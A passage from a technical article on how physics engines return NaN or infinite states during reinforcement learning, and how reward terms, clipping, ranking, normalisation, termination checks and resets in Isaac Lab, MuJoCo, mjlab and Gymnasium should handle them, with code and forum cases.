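PhysX, the engine that Isaac Lab normally uses, can also return NaN. In the forum thread *Isaacgym preview 4 actor root state returns nans with isaacgymenvs-style task*, a user of Isaac Lab's predecessor, Isaac Gym, described a task that simulated a cylinder dropping onto a plane. The cylinder's position and velocity were NaN after the first simulation step, but the program raised no error until those values reached the policy network. When the user let the physics run for longer between actions, it looked stable, and the cylinder fell and came to rest.

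The cause was in the reset code. The program had copied the cylinder's initial state before the simulator filled it in, so all four numbers of its orientation quaternion were zero. Each reset wrote that invalid orientation into the simulation, where the physics turned it into NaN. Refreshing the state before copying it fixed the problem.

If the network had accepted the NaN, the checks in the user's posted code would not have caught it. The code applies a penalty for leaving the permitted area if `abs(x) > boundary`, which is false for NaN, so the reward would have stayed NaN. The same comparison is supposed to trigger a reset, but a later line overwrites its result, even for finite positions. Only the 500-step time limit could have ended the episode, and the reset that followed would have written the invalid orientation again.

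PhysX gives some warning when it runs in Omniverse, Nvidia's simulation platform. In the thread *Invalid PhysX transform detected*, a user training a robot got that warning, then an error from the collision-detection code. A reply explained that both messages meant a body's position or orientation contained infinity or NaN. A February 2023 log in the thread *Illegal BroadPhaseUpdateData* shows the same warning for at least five parts of one simulated car within two milliseconds. The reply there named incorrect input values as the most likely cause. These messages help find the first affected body, but a termination check that reads only the robot's state won't respond to them.

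### Engines that stop or drop a body

Simulink, MathWorks' tool for simulating systems built from block diagrams, stops with an error when the rate of change of a state is not finite. In *reinforcement learning will suddenly stop during the training process*, 嘻嘻 (2023) reported this error while training an agent to control a system with three inputs and three outputs. The first reply suggested looking for a division by zero, but 嘻嘻 found no fault in the model.

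A second reply pointed out that the agent might be driving a state towards infinity. If the agent learns a gain k and lets it become negative, a force that should pull the system back to rest pushes it away. For a 1 kg mass with a force of −kx and k = −1, most starting states grow roughly as eᵗ and pass the 64-bit floating-point limit after about 710 seconds. The real system would diverge too, so a shorter time step would not help. The remedies are to limit the gain, penalize large states, or end the episode well before the numbers overflow.

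Stopping with an error keeps the reward code from scoring an invalid state, but it also interrupts training. If the developer catches the error so that training can continue, the training code has to supply a reward and a termination signal for the failed step, because the simulator returned neither.

Bullet, an open-source engine, can stop simulating a single body while the rest of the scene keeps moving. Its long-standing C++ collision code computes a box around each moving body and disables the body unless the size of the box is below a fixed limit. A NaN size is never below the limit, so the test also catches a box with NaN coordinates. The disabled body keeps its last stored position. If that position is finite, a reward for forward speed is zero from then on. A robot that has to avoid the disabled body may find its path clear, and a task that rewards keeping an object still may reward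 the robot for an object that the engine no longer simulates.

### Testing an unfamiliar engine

Documentation often leaves these details out, and they can change between versions, so it is worth testing the installed engine directly. The test writes an invalid value into the state, advances the simulation by one step and inspects the result. For MuJoCo in Python it looks like this:

```
for bad in (nan, inf, 1e9, 1e11):
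    data = MjData(model)
    mj_step(model, data, nstep=100)    # moves the clock away from zero
    before = data.time
    data.qpos[0] = bad
    mj_step(model, data)
    print(bad, data.qpos[0], data.time - before, data.warning.number)
```

The two large numbers, 10⁹ and 10¹¹, lie on either side of MuJoCo's limit. At the default step of 0.002 seconds, the clock is at 0.2 seconds before the test. With the automatic reset on, NaN, infinity and 10¹¹ should each return the position to near its reference value and set the clock back by 0.198 seconds. 10⁹ should stay in the state while the clock advances normally. The test has to call `mj_step`, because `mj_forward`, which computes accelerations without advancing time, omits the checks.

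In another engine, a NaN state with a normally advancing clock means the engine keeps simulating, and an exception means it stops. If one body no longer responds to forces while the others move as usual, the engine has stopped simulating that body. A finite state near the starting pose suggests a reset, even if the engine has no clock to confirm it. Running a second step also helps, because an engine that checks the state only at the start of an update may return one bad state before handling it.

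Bad values can also enter a simulation through the motor commands. DeepMind's *engine_forward_test.cc*, a test file from MuJoCo 2.2.2, covers this case. A huge command raises a warning if the motor has no limits, but not if MuJoCo clamps the command to a permitted range. NaN raises the warning even for a clamped motor, so clamping commands doesn't remove NaN.

For an engine that runs many copies of a simulation at once, the test should put NaN into one copy and check the others. MuJoCo's introductory example for MuJoCo Warp is a convenient starting point because it throws a ball at 100 different velocities and prints the positions after one step. Replacing one velocity with NaN shows whether the other 99 balls still move correctly. The developer should repeat the test through the full training environment, because a wrapper such as dm_control can change the response, and again after every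 engine upgrade or move from CPU to GPU.

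## Computing rewards from non-finite values

When an engine returns an invalid state, the training software usually computes a reward from it as it would from any other state. Depending on how the developer wrote the reward, the result can be NaN, an ordinary-looking number or the best score the task allows.

### Common reward terms

Most locomotion rewards are weighted sums of terms. mjlab's *Rewards* explains that each term is a function that returns one number per copy of the task, and that a negative weight turns the term into a penalty. The table shows what some common terms contribute, including several from Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*. The constant σ sets how quickly a tracking term falls as the error grows.

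| Term | Infinite input | NaN input |
|---|---|---|
| −distance, or −speed² | −infinity | NaN |
| exp(−error²/σ²) | 0, its worst value | NaN |
| 1 − tanh(distance/σ) | 0, its worst value | NaN |
| forward speed | +infinity (**best**) or −infinity | NaN |
| −(joint speed above the limit), capped at 1 | −1 | NaN |
| −energy/distance covered | 0 if only the distance is infinite (**best**) | NaN |
| +1 if distance < 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
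| −1 if contact force > limit | −1 | 0 (**best**) |
| −1 unless some foot's contact force > 1 | 0 (**best**) | −1 |
| +1 unless the fall test `0.2 > z` is true | +1 for z = +infinity (**best**) | +1 (**best**) |

The smooth terms return NaN when given NaN, so the failure stays visible, but they can hide infinity. With σ = 0.5, the exponential term is already zero in 32-bit arithmetic at a speed error of about 5 metres per second, so an infinite speed gets the same reward as a finite speed with that error. The cap on joint speed has a similar effect. Isaac Lab limits the excess to 1 radian per second per joint, to avoid huge penalties according to a code comment, so an infinitely fast joint gets the same penalty as one that is 1 radian per second over its limit.

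Threshold tests turn NaN into an ordinary number, which can help or hurt the agent depending on what the test is for. Isaac Lab tests contact forces with `> threshold` in two functions. One counts unwanted contacts, such as a knee hitting the floor, and a NaN force adds nothing to the count. The other penalises a robot when none of its desired contacts is present. A NaN force counts as no contact here, so the robot receives the penalty.

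The first function also keeps a short history of forces and compares the largest with the threshold. PyTorch's `max` returns NaN if any value in the history is NaN. The function can therefore also miss the penalty for a knee that hit the floor hard two updates before the simulation failed.

Isaac Lab gives a survival bonus to every copy of the environment that the termination checks have not ended, regardless of its physics state. If the fall test does not end the episode when the robot's height is NaN, the agent keeps receiving a point per step.

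Adding the reward terms usually exposes a NaN, because the sum is NaN if any term is. The sum is also NaN if it combines an infinite speed bonus with an infinite energy penalty. A NaN term still makes the sum NaN when its weight is zero, because 0 × NaN is NaN. mbronzi-saifh (2026), in *NaN metrics affect reward (even with weight=0.0)*, reported this in `verifiers`, a library that scores a model's attempts during training. A zero-weight metric, meant only for logging, returned NaN and made the whole reward NaN. The proposed fix left zero-weight terms out of the sum. A maintainer preferred to raise an error, because later code requires every metric to be a number.

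### min, max and clip

Developers often use `min`, `max` or `clip` to keep a reward term within bounds. If the term is NaN, the result depends on the language, the library and sometimes the order of the arguments.

Python's built-in `max` starts with its first argument and switches to a later one only if it is greater. Greater-than comparisons with NaN are always false, so `max(0, NaN)` gives 0 and `max(NaN, 0)` gives NaN. The C expression `a > b ? a : b` gives the opposite results because it returns `b` whenever the comparison is false.

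The 2019 edition of IEEE 754 defines maximum and minimum operations whose results do not depend on the order of comparison. `maximum` returns NaN if either argument is NaN, while `maximumNumber` returns the number if only one argument is NaN. `minimum` and `minimumNumber` follow the same rules. Canon (2018), writing to the developers of the LLVM compiler, welcomed the removal of the older operations because they were not associative, so the maximum of three values could depend on which two the program compared first. That matters on a GPU, which compares many pairs in parallel. The standard only recommends the new operations, so a language need not provide them.

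C's `fmax` treats NaN as missing data, so given a number and a NaN, it returns the number, as cppreference explains. NumPy, JAX and PyTorch each offer both this behaviour and a version that returns NaN. In PyTorch, `torch.fmax` returns the number and `torch.maximum` returns NaN, according to *torch.fmax*. In CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, `fmaxf` also returns the number. So does `cuda::maximum`, even though functions called `maximum` return NaN in the three Python libraries. NVIDIA's *cuda::maximum and cuda::minimum* explains that it calls `fmax` instead of using a comparison. For pairs of 16-bit numbers, CUDA has a separate `__hmax2_nan`, which Rust's *Function f16x2_max_nan* describes as letting NaN pass through.

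| Function | 0, NaN | NaN, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Python `max` | 0 | NaN |
| C `a > b ? a : b` | NaN | 0 |
| C `fmax`; `fmax` in NumPy, PyTorch and JAX; CUDA `fmaxf` and `cuda::maximum`; IEEE `maximumNumber` | 0 | 0 |
| `maximum` in NumPy, PyTorch and JAX; CUDA `__hmax2_nan`; IEEE `maximum` | NaN | NaN |

Moving a reward function from one library to another can change its result without raising an error. Isaac Lab's contact-force penalty subtracts the permitted force from the measured one and applies `clip(min=0.0)`, which returns NaN when the measured force is NaN. If a developer rewrites it in CUDA as `fmaxf(force - limit, 0.0f)`, the penalty is 0 instead.

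Clipping on both sides has one more trap. The six expressions below all limit a reward r to between −10 and 10, and they agree for every number, including the infinities. For NaN they give three different answers:

| Code | Result for r = NaN |
|---|---|
| NumPy: `np.clip(r, -10, 10)` | NaN |
| Python: `min(max(r, -10), 10)` | NaN |
| Python: `min(10, max(-10, r))` | −10 |
| Python: `max(-10, min(10, r))` | 10 |
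| C: `fmin(fmax(r, -10), 10)` | −10 |
| C: `fmax(fmin(r, 10), -10)` | 10 |

In the last four rows, the inner function replaces NaN with its own bound, and the outer function returns that bound unchanged. If the program applies the upper bound first, a failed simulation receives the highest possible reward.

The ready-made tools are safer for NaN because they preserve it. Gymnasium's reward-clipping wrapper uses `np.clip`, and PyTorch's *RewardClipping* transform clamps values. But all of these methods turn plus infinity into 10, which looks the same as a 10 the agent earned, so the test for non-finite values has to come before the clip.

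### Choosing the best candidate

Evolutionary algorithms, hyperparameter searches and scripts that save the best policy all compare scores. An infinite score beats every finite one, and no later candidate can surpass it. The effect of a NaN score depends on the code. A common loop is:

```
if score > best: best, winner = score, candidate
```

If a program replaces `best` only when a new score is greater, a NaN score can't replace a finite best, because the comparison is false. But if the program sets `best` to the first candidate's score and that score is NaN, no later candidate replaces it. Starting `best` at minus infinity avoids this.

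The negated comparison that made the fall test fail-closed is wrong for this loop. `if not (score <= best)` accepts NaN as the new best and then accepts the next candidate, however poor, because `score <= best` is false when either value is NaN. The loop should use `if score > best`, which directly tests for the acceptable case.

Library functions for ranking have their own conventions. For three candidates with scores of 3, NaN and 1, they select as follows:

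| Code | Selected score |
|---|---|
| `np.argmax(scores)` | NaN |
| `np.argsort(scores)[-1]` | NaN |
| `np.argsort(-scores)[0]` | 3 |
| `np.nanargmax(scores)` | 3 |
| Python `max(scores)` | 3, but NaN if the NaN comes first |
| Python `sorted(scores)[-1]` | 1 |

NumPy sorts NaN to the end, so taking the last item of an ascending sort selects the failed candidate. Negating the scores before sorting and taking the first item selects the highest real score. PyTorch's `topk` also ranks NaN above every number. In this example, the NaN is the middle of three scores, so Python's `sorted` compares each real score only with the NaN, finds nothing out of order and leaves the list unchanged. Taking the last item then selects the lowest real score.

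Functions that skip NaN, such as `nanargmax`, do not skip plus infinity. It is safer to replace every non-finite score with minus infinity before ranking, and to check that at least one finite score remains. If none does, `argmax` returns the first candidate even though its score was not finite.

### Training statistics and gradients

Training software often keeps a running mean of rewards or observations so that it can rescale them. A typical update, after the nth reward r, is

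mean ← mean + (r − mean)/n

If r is NaN, the running mean becomes NaN and stays NaN. If r is infinite, the mean becomes infinite, and the next finite reward makes it NaN because the update subtracts infinity from infinity. Resetting the episode doesn't help, because the training software keeps the mean, not the simulator. Every later reward that the program rescales with this mean becomes NaN, in every copy of the task.

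A large finite value can do lasting damage as well. Suppose a program has recorded a million rewards of ordinary size and a failing simulation adds one of 10¹⁰. The mean rises to about 10,000 and the standard deviation to about 10⁷. Rescaling then shrinks a difference of 1 between two rewards to about 10⁻⁷, so the policy learns almost nothing from it.

Many algorithms, including the widely used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), also compute an advantage for each action, an estimate of how much better it turned out than expected. They often rescale the advantages across a batch:

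Aᵢ ← (Aᵢ − mean of A) / (standard deviation of A)

When advantages are normalized across a batch, one NaN makes the mean NaN, and subtracting that mean makes every advantage NaN. If 4,096 copies of the environment each contribute 24 steps, one bad value corrupts all 98,304 advantages. An infinite advantage has the same effect, because computing the standard deviation involves subtracting infinity from infinity, which gives NaN.

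The damage also runs backwards in time. The usual method of estimating advantages works from the last step to the first:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ(1 − dₜ)Aₜ₊₁

Here δₜ is the temporal-difference error at step t, γ and λ are constants below 1, and dₜ is 1 if the episode ended at that step and 0 otherwise. The factor (1 − dₜ) is meant to keep one episode's results out of the previous one. But if Aₜ₊₁ is NaN, multiplying it by zero still gives NaN, which then spreads into the previous episode even if that episode had no bad values. Code that selects with `where(done, 0, next_advantage)` avoids this.

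NaN in the advantages passes into the gradient, which the optimiser uses to update the network's weights. The gradient is an average over the batch, so one sample can make it NaN. Limiting the gradient's length, a common precaution, can spread NaN from one layer to all the others. The program computes a single length for all the weights and scales each layer's gradient by the permitted length divided by that length. If one layer's gradient contains NaN, the computed length is NaN, and so is every layer's gradient after scaling. The precaution works against gradients that are large but have not yet overflowed.

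A NaN in a training report can also have a harmless-looking cause. In *NaNs in reward fields in `results` dict*, a user of the training library Ray found that the mean, minimum and maximum episode rewards were all NaN after 128 steps. The user suspected that no episode had ended, leaving nothing to average. A failed simulation with a fail-open termination check can produce the same report, because its episodes don't end either.

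Averages that skip NaN hide failed episodes. If half the episodes produce NaN rewards, `nanmean` returns the average of the other half. That average can rise as more of the difficult episodes fail, so the report also needs a count of skipped values.

### Replacing NaN with zero

A quick way to keep training running is to replace non-finite values with ordinary ones. By default, PyTorch's *torch.nan_to_num* turns NaN into 0 and plus infinity into the largest finite value, and JAX has the same defaults. Checks for non-finite values miss the replacement for infinity, but it is still larger than any real reward, and adding two such rewards overflows to infinity again.

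mjlab's reward code silently replaces both NaN and infinity with 0.0. For observations, mjlab leaves the choice to the developer. The default is no check, and the alternatives are to replace bad values silently, to replace them and log a warning, or to stop with an error. The warning names the observation and the copies affected, which makes it more useful for finding a fault than the silent option.

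TorchOpt's *nan_to_num* replaces non-finite updates to a network's weights. Zero is a neutral replacement there because it leaves a weight unchanged, but a reward of zero is neutral only if ordinary rewards include both positive and negative values.

Replacing NaN rewards with 0 can make breaking the simulation score higher than solving the task. For example, a robot arm might receive a reward at each step equal to minus its distance from a target that starts half a metre away. A policy that closes the gap evenly over 50 steps and then stays at the target scores about −12.5. A policy that holds still for ten steps and then breaks the simulation scores −5, because every later NaN reward is replaced with 0, the highest reward the task can give. An aircraft-braking task had a similar flaw, in which a force that overflowed was counted as zero.

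Replacing NaN with 0 in each term can also produce the highest possible score when the reward includes a bonus. mjlab's sample configuration adds a bonus of 1 for not having terminated and subtracts a penalty of 0.0001 times the sum of the squared joint torques. If the torques are NaN and no check ends the episode, the penalty becomes 0 and the total is 1, which a working robot could reach only by using no torque. Replacing the NaN after adding the terms would give 0, which is a low score here but would still be the best possible score for the robot arm.

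Replacing a non-finite value can destroy information it carries. In *My sonar gets -inf which stops my program* (2022), a user reported that a sonar reading of minus infinity made the reward minus infinity and the network's output abnormal. A reply suggested filtering out such readings. The question was posted on the support site for ROS, a robotics framework in which, by convention, a range sensor returns minus infinity when an object is too close to measure. Discarding the reading would hide an imminent collision, so it is better to substitute the sensor's minimum range.

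In the Ray forum thread *Policy returning NaN weights and NaN biases*, MrDracoG described using PPO to train a network to control a robot's joints. Within 200 training iterations, the joint states became NaN, and eventually every copy of the environment returned a reward of 0.0. Sending the joints repeated large actions by hand also made the engine return NaN. MrDracoG therefore narrowed the range of actions, but the problem persisted through 30 million steps, and most of the weights in the saved policy were NaN.

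Large actions were probably not the whole cause. MrDracoG later made the program stop at the first NaN and found it in an action from the network. The gradients had become NaN during training, and the optimiser had written them into the weights. This took more than 50 million steps with one group of training settings and about 30,000 with another. It is unclear from the posts how the environment turned NaN states into zero rewards, or whether zero was a good score in that task. The posts are evidence that a failure can reach the training software as an ordinary-looking reward, but not that the policy learned to cause the failure.

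### A safer order

These failures are easier to prevent if the program tests the state, computes the reward, tests the reward, and only then aggregates. For a batch of robots, with limits chosen for the task, the code could look like this:

```
# 1. test the state
ok = (abs(qpos) <= 1000).all(-1) & (abs(qvel) <= 1000).all(-1)

# 2. compute the reward
reward = compute_reward(state, action)

# 3. test the reward, before any clipping
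ok = ok & (abs(reward) <= 100)

# 4. aggregate
failures += (~ok).sum()
reward_stats.update(reward[ok])
reward = where(ok, reward, failure_reward)
```

Both tests are fail-closed, so they reject NaN. Their limits also reject infinity and implausibly large numbers. A reward limit of 100 is well above the Ant's real rewards. In MuJoCo with automatic resets on, `ok` should also include the clock comparison, because a silently reset robot passes both tests.

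The state test has to come first because bounded terms can turn an infinite state into a normal reward. Another reason is that mjlab computes rewards before it refreshes the quantities it derives from positions and velocities, so those quantities are one physics update old. A reward that uses only derived quantities can still be finite on the step when the positions first become NaN. If the reward uses accelerations or sensor readings, the state test should cover them too.

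The second test is still necessary because a valid state can produce an invalid reward. A reward for moving towards a target often divides the vector to the target by its length. When the robot reaches the target exactly, that calculation is 0/0, so the reward is NaN. Unity's ML-Agents, a toolkit for training agents in a game engine, raises an error when a program tries to add a NaN to an agent's reward, as a user reported in *About MA-POCA training agents, the results is so bad*. The error message includes the name of the function that received the NaN, which narrows the search for its source.

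The last step needs `where` because multiplying the rewards by `ok` would leave the NaN in place. The statistics include only the valid rewards, and the failure count is the number of rewards left out. The value of `failure_reward` depends on what the agent could have earned in the rest of the episode, and therefore on how the episode ends.

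## Ending and resetting an episode that has diverged

Training software resets a simulation only after its episode ends. Gymnasium's `Autoreset` wrapper, for example, resets an environment only after it reports termination or truncation. If the torso height is NaN and the fall test is fail-open, the environment reports neither, and the diverged simulation keeps producing invalid data until the time limit.

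Rare failures add up when thousands of copies run in parallel. Suppose a program trains on 4,096 copies of the Ant, and each copy has a 1-in-100,000 chance of diverging at each step. About 1% of the 1,000-step episodes then diverge, on average halfway through. If only the time limit ends them, about 20 copies are invalid at any moment. If a check ends each failed episode at once, a single copy is invalid for one step about every 24 steps of the batch. With neither a check nor a time limit, failed copies accumulate, and after 100,000 steps 63% of them produce only NaN. These figures assume that the program discards invalid rewards, since a single one can otherwise corrupt the training statistics for every copy.

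### Termination checks in existing code

A range test such as `0.2 <= z <= 1.0` ends the episode when z is NaN if the code treats a false result as failure, but the test doesn't cover the rest of the state. In the table below, a separate object is anything not attached to the robot, such as a box it has to push.

| Check | NaN in torso height | NaN in one joint's speed | NaN in a separate object |
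|---|---|---|---|
| Height range alone | ends | continues | continues |
| Ant in Gymnasium and MushroomRL: finite state and height range | ends | ends | ends |
| Isaac Lab's height and joint-speed tests | continues | continues | continues |
| mjlab's `nan_detection` | ends | ends | ends |
| Time limit alone | continues | continues | continues |

A NaN in one joint soon spreads to the torso height, but a separate object can stay NaN for a whole episode while the robot walks normally. A check on torso height will never detect the object's NaN.

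MushroomRL's finiteness test covers positions and velocities, while mjlab's NaN guard also covers accelerations, sensor readings and the constraint solver's stored starting guess. MushroomRL doesn't separately check the forward-speed term in its reward, so the last reward of a failed episode can be NaN even though the episode ends correctly. On MuJoCo's default settings, silent resets remove most NaN values before any of these tests run.

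Other research code also combines a fall test with a finiteness test. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated animals to reproduce recorded movements, describes a running task that ends if the torso drops too low or tilts too far, or if NaN appears in the simulation state. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a fall, a large pitch angle, and NaN or infinity in the state as termination conditions. The list is part of a prompt used to have a language model score the robot's actions, with negative scores for actions that lead to termination. An action that produces NaN or infinity in the state should therefore get a negative score.

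*MuJoCo Playground* (2025) presents a collection of robot tasks for GPU training. Its joystick tasks, in which a robot follows speed commands, end if the robot turns upside down. That test catches NaN only if it is written to fail closed. In the task of getting up from the floor, a training episode also ends if the robot uses more than 400 watts. A power limit can catch a diverging simulation while its values are still finite, because joint speeds of thousands of radians per second imply an impossible power. Tabanpour, Howell and colleagues have since released version 1.0 of *MuJoCo Playground* (2026), so the current tasks may differ.

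None of the ready-made functions in Isaac Lab's termination file tests directly for non-finite values. A developer can add one:

```
def state_invalid(env):
    robot = env.scene["robot"].data
    ok = (abs(robot.root_pos_w) <= 10_000).all(-1)
    ok &= (abs(robot.joint_pos) <= 100).all(-1)
    ok &= (abs(robot.joint_vel) <= 1_000).all(-1)
    return ~ok
```

The limits are only examples. The position limit has to be large because `root_pos_w` is a world coordinate and the copies of the environment are laid out side by side in one world. Any object that matters to the task needs its own line.

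A configuration option can disable a good check. In Gymnasium's Ant, turning off `terminate_when_unhealthy` removes both the finiteness test and the fall test. Version 5 of Gymnasium's MuJoCo tasks corrected a related fault. With termination on, earlier versions gave the bonus for being healthy on the final step, when the robot was already unhealthy.

### Terminated or truncated

The environment also has to label the end of the episode. Most learning algorithms train on the reward of each step plus an estimate of what the agent will earn afterwards, and the label decides whether they include that estimate. The Farama Foundation gives the rule for Q-learning, which estimates the future value Q of each action in a state:

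- if the state is terminal, target = reward
- otherwise, target = reward + γ × the highest Q in the next state

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. A truncated episode falls under the second case, because the robot could have carried on with more time. Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, originally returned a single flag, `done`, for both kinds of ending. When the Foundation checked the top four search results for a tutorial on one popular algorithm in July 2022, only one handled both kinds of ending correctly.

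Reporting a failed simulation as truncation instead of termination can make a large difference to the return the agent receives. An Ant that walks at 1 metre per second earns about 2 points per step, so with γ = 0.99 its discounted future reward is about 200. If the environment reports termination, the agent gets none of this. If it reports truncation, the program uses the network to estimate the value of the final state, and the estimate for a NaN state is NaN. After a silent reset, the final state is a robot standing at the start, so the agent receives roughly the full 200 for a step that broke the simulation. A fail-open check leads to truncation by default, because only the time limit then ends the episode.

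Termination with an explicit failure reward is a safer default than truncation, and mjlab's example registers `nan_detection` that way, with `time_out=False`. Truncation is still defensible, because the Foundation defines it as an ending for reasons outside the task, which fits a numerical failure. The program could credit the agent with the estimated value of the last valid state, so that the failure would neither help nor hurt it. That seems fair when the engine causes the failure, as it did when PhysX threw the can out of the basket. But the last valid state of a blow-up may contain speeds that the network has never met in training, so its estimate could be far off. Truncation also would not penalize a policy that causes failures.

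Even the right label may not keep NaN out of the target. The Foundation's post also gives a more compact version of its rule:

`reward + (not terminated) * discount factor * max Q(next state)`

For ordinary numbers the two versions agree. If the next state is NaN, its Q is NaN, and multiplying by zero leaves NaN. zifanwu (2024), in *CAL*, published code for safe reinforcement learning that uses the multiplied form, as many implementations do. The environment can protect such code by replacing the final observation:

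```
ok         = state_is_valid(state)             # fail-closed, whole state
fallen     = ~(height >= 0.2)
terminated = fallen | ~ok
truncated  = (steps >= 1000) & ~terminated
reward     = where(ok, reward, failure_reward)
next_obs   = where(ok[:, None], next_obs, 0.0)
```

The zeros in the last line don't affect learning, because the algorithm multiplies their value by zero. To count numerical failures separately from falls, a program should count `~ok`, since `fallen` is also true when the height is NaN.

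### How large the penalty has to be

When an episode terminates, the agent's future reward counts as zero, which is a loss in a task with mostly positive rewards. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) uses this to teach legged robots to respect limits, with each violation bringing a probability of losing all future reward. When ordinary rewards are negative, the agent instead has an incentive to end the episode, because zero is better than the reward it would get by continuing.

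Take a task that gives −1 per step until the robot reaches a goal, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 200 steps. A robot that never gets there scores

−(1 − 0.99²⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99) = −86.6

The rest of the table uses the same formula. In the last four rows, the robot receives −1 on each of the first five steps, and the sixth step breaks the simulation and returns the failure reward.

| Outcome | Discounted score |
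|---|---|
| Never reaches the goal | −86.6 |
| Reaches the goal after 50 steps | −39.5 |
| Breaks the simulation, failure reward 0 | −4.9 |
| Breaks the simulation, failure reward −10 | −14.4 |
| Breaks the simulation, failure reward −86 | −86.7 |
| Breaks the simulation, failure reward −100 | −100.0 |

Without a penalty, the agent gets a higher return by breaking the simulation than by solving the task. The penalty has to be larger than the discounted reward the agent would have lost over the remaining 195 steps, which is (1 − 0.99¹⁹⁵)/0.01, or about 86. mjlab's defaults come close to the unpenalized termination in the third row, because its reward code replaces a NaN reward with 0 and `nan_detection` then ends the episode. A developer who uses both in a task with negative rewards has to add the penalty separately.

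How large the penalty must be depends on the training method. An algorithm that handles truncation correctly accounts for the negative rewards that would follow the 200-step limit. It learns that wandering for ever is worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, so the penalty must exceed 100. An evolutionary algorithm that sums undiscounted rewards needs a penalty above 195. A general choice is a final reward slightly below the lowest possible one-step reward divided by 1 − γ.

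If the training software clips rewards to between −10 and 10, a failure reward of −100 becomes −10, and the agent is back at −14.4. The 2025 *MuJoCo Playground* tasks include a termination penalty but clip the total reward so that it never falls below zero. The penalty can therefore do no more than cancel the reward of the final step. An agent in those tasks still can't gain by ending an episode early, because no future can be worth less than the zero that follows termination. But a robot that earns very little has only a weak incentive to avoid failure.

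Shifting all rewards upwards would have the same effect on the −1 task, but a robot that earns reward at every step until it reaches the goal has an incentive to avoid the goal.

A collision penalty that looks large can still be too small. In MathWorks' *Soft Actor Critic loses learning after some training*, a user described a robot that received −100 for a collision and +100 for reaching its target, both of which ended the episode. The robot seemed to learn the task and later lost the ability, and the person who replied thought it was heading straight for obstacles. Unstable training could explain this, but so could a penalty on each step. With γ = 0.99, any per-step penalty above 1 makes an immediate collision better than wandering forever.

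### Safety Gym and Evolution Gym

Safety Gym, OpenAI's benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, sends robots to goals past hazards and records safety costs separately from the reward. It runs on an older Python interface to MuJoCo that turns the engine's instability warnings into exceptions. The modified copy that zifanwu published handles such an exception like this:

```
self.done = True
reward = self.reward_exception      # -10 by default
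info['cost_exception'] = 1.0
```

The failure reward replaces the ordinary reward, so a NaN in the ordinary reward can't affect it. In the navigation tasks, the robot's reward is the distance it moves towards the goal, plus 1 for arriving. Standing still earns 0, so a penalty of 10 is enough to make a crash worse than standing still.

The safety costs are less well protected. On an ordinary step, the code adds up the individual costs and stores the total as `cost`. On a crash, it sets `cost_exception` to 1 but skips that calculation, so `cost` is missing. Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.suite_safety_gym* (2020), a wrapper that connects Safety Gym to another training library, fills in missing entries with 0 and passes the total to the learning algorithm. A step that crashed the simulator is then counted as having no violation. Adding `cost_exception` to the total would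 fix this.

Safety Gym also uses the old single `done` flag for both crashes and time limits. The Horizon Robotics wrapper works around this by ending each episode one step before Safety Gym's own limit, so the learning algorithm receives a time-out as the wrapper's truncation and the environment's own flag no longer signals one. The learning code in zifanwu's repository ignores the end of the episode when it handles Safety Gym's costs, so after a crash it estimates future costs from whatever observation the environment returned last.

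Evolution Gym, a benchmark in which an optimiser designs soft robots as well as their controllers, detects instability in the simulator itself. According to Evolution Gym's *Creating a New Env*, the simulator's `step` function returns true once the simulation is in an unstable state from which it can't recover. The tutorial's walking task then computes the reward in this order:

```
reward = com_2[0] - com_1[0]     # distance moved forward
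if done:
    reward -= 3.0
if com_2[0] > 28:                # end of the ground
    done = True
    reward += 1.0
```

The penalty is subtracted from the distance reward instead of replacing it. If the final positions are NaN, the reward is still NaN. If they are finite but wrong, the failure can increase the agent's reward. If an instability throws a robot from x = 5 to x = 40, the robot gets 35 for distance, loses 3, and gets 1 for reaching the end, a total of 33. Walking to the end from x = 5 would earn about 24. Setting `reward = -3.0` on failure, and checking for the goal only if the simulation is still stable, fixes both problems.

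The penalty of 3.0 is reasonable for that task, since a robot that stands still earns 0. The tutorial gives no general rule for choosing the penalty, so a developer would have to work it out again for a task that subtracts reward at every step.

### When the penalty keeps the agent away from the task

A larger penalty is not always safer. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that on the hardest terrain, such as stepping stones and balance beams, policies trained from scratch tend to stop in front of an obstacle to avoid falling. Its main reward decays exponentially with the squared speed error, and a separate term rewards staying upright, so a robot that stands still keeps part of its reward. The finding concerns falls, but an agent whose episode ends because of a numerical failure receives the same kind of signal.

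Suppose that in the −1 task the robot has to complete a grasp at step 30 to reach the goal, which it then reaches at step 50, and that the simulation sometimes fails during the grasp through no fault of the policy. A robot that avoids the grasp scores −86.6. The table shows how often the simulation has to fail before avoiding the grasp becomes the better choice.

| Penalty | Failure rate at which avoidance pays |
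|---|---|
| 86 | 94% |
| 100 | 78% |
| 300 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 6% |

With a penalty just above the threshold, the agent will still try a grasp that fails most of the time, but with one ten times larger, it will avoid a grasp that works nine times out of ten. An agent that is still learning will stop trying grasps at a smaller penalty than the table suggests, because many of its successful grasps won't lead to the goal.

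If the simulation fails at every grasp, the episode resets before the policy can receive a reward for grasping, so the policy never learns to grasp, and no penalty helps. mjlab's documentation uses this case to warn that `nan_detection` is "a band-aid, not a cure". The training run still looks healthy, since it neither crashes nor produces NaN in the network. mjlab logs how often the check ends an episode under `Episode_Termination/nan_term`, and its documentation advises developers to watch that figure and to find the cause of the NaN before relying on the check. It also helps to record where in the task the failures happen, because the overall rate can be low even when failures are frequent at a critical step such as grasping.

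### What the reset has to clear

After termination, the program returns the robot to a starting pose. Resetting its positions and velocities isn't enough if a non-finite value remains elsewhere.

| What may keep a NaN | What happens in the new episode |
|---|---|
| Solver warm start | the first force calculation starts from NaN |
| Controller memory, such as an integral term or a smoothed action | every later command is NaN |
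| Previous action or observation history | the policy receives NaN and returns NaN |
| Stored quantities in the reward, such as the last distance to the goal | the first reward is NaN |
| Actuator activations, or bodies whose position the program sets directly | NaN re-enters the physics |

To save time, MuJoCo's solver warm-starts each calculation from the previous step's accelerations. `mj_resetData` clears these stored values along with the rest of the simulation data. *Source code for loco_mujoco.environments.base*, from the locomotion task library LocoMuJoCo, calls this function in its `reset`. Code that only writes new values into `qpos` and `qvel` leaves the old stored accelerations in place.

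**Controller memory** often lives outside the physics engine, where `mj_resetData` can't reach it. In several *MuJoCo Playground* tasks, the policy's action changes the target angle of each joint by a small amount:

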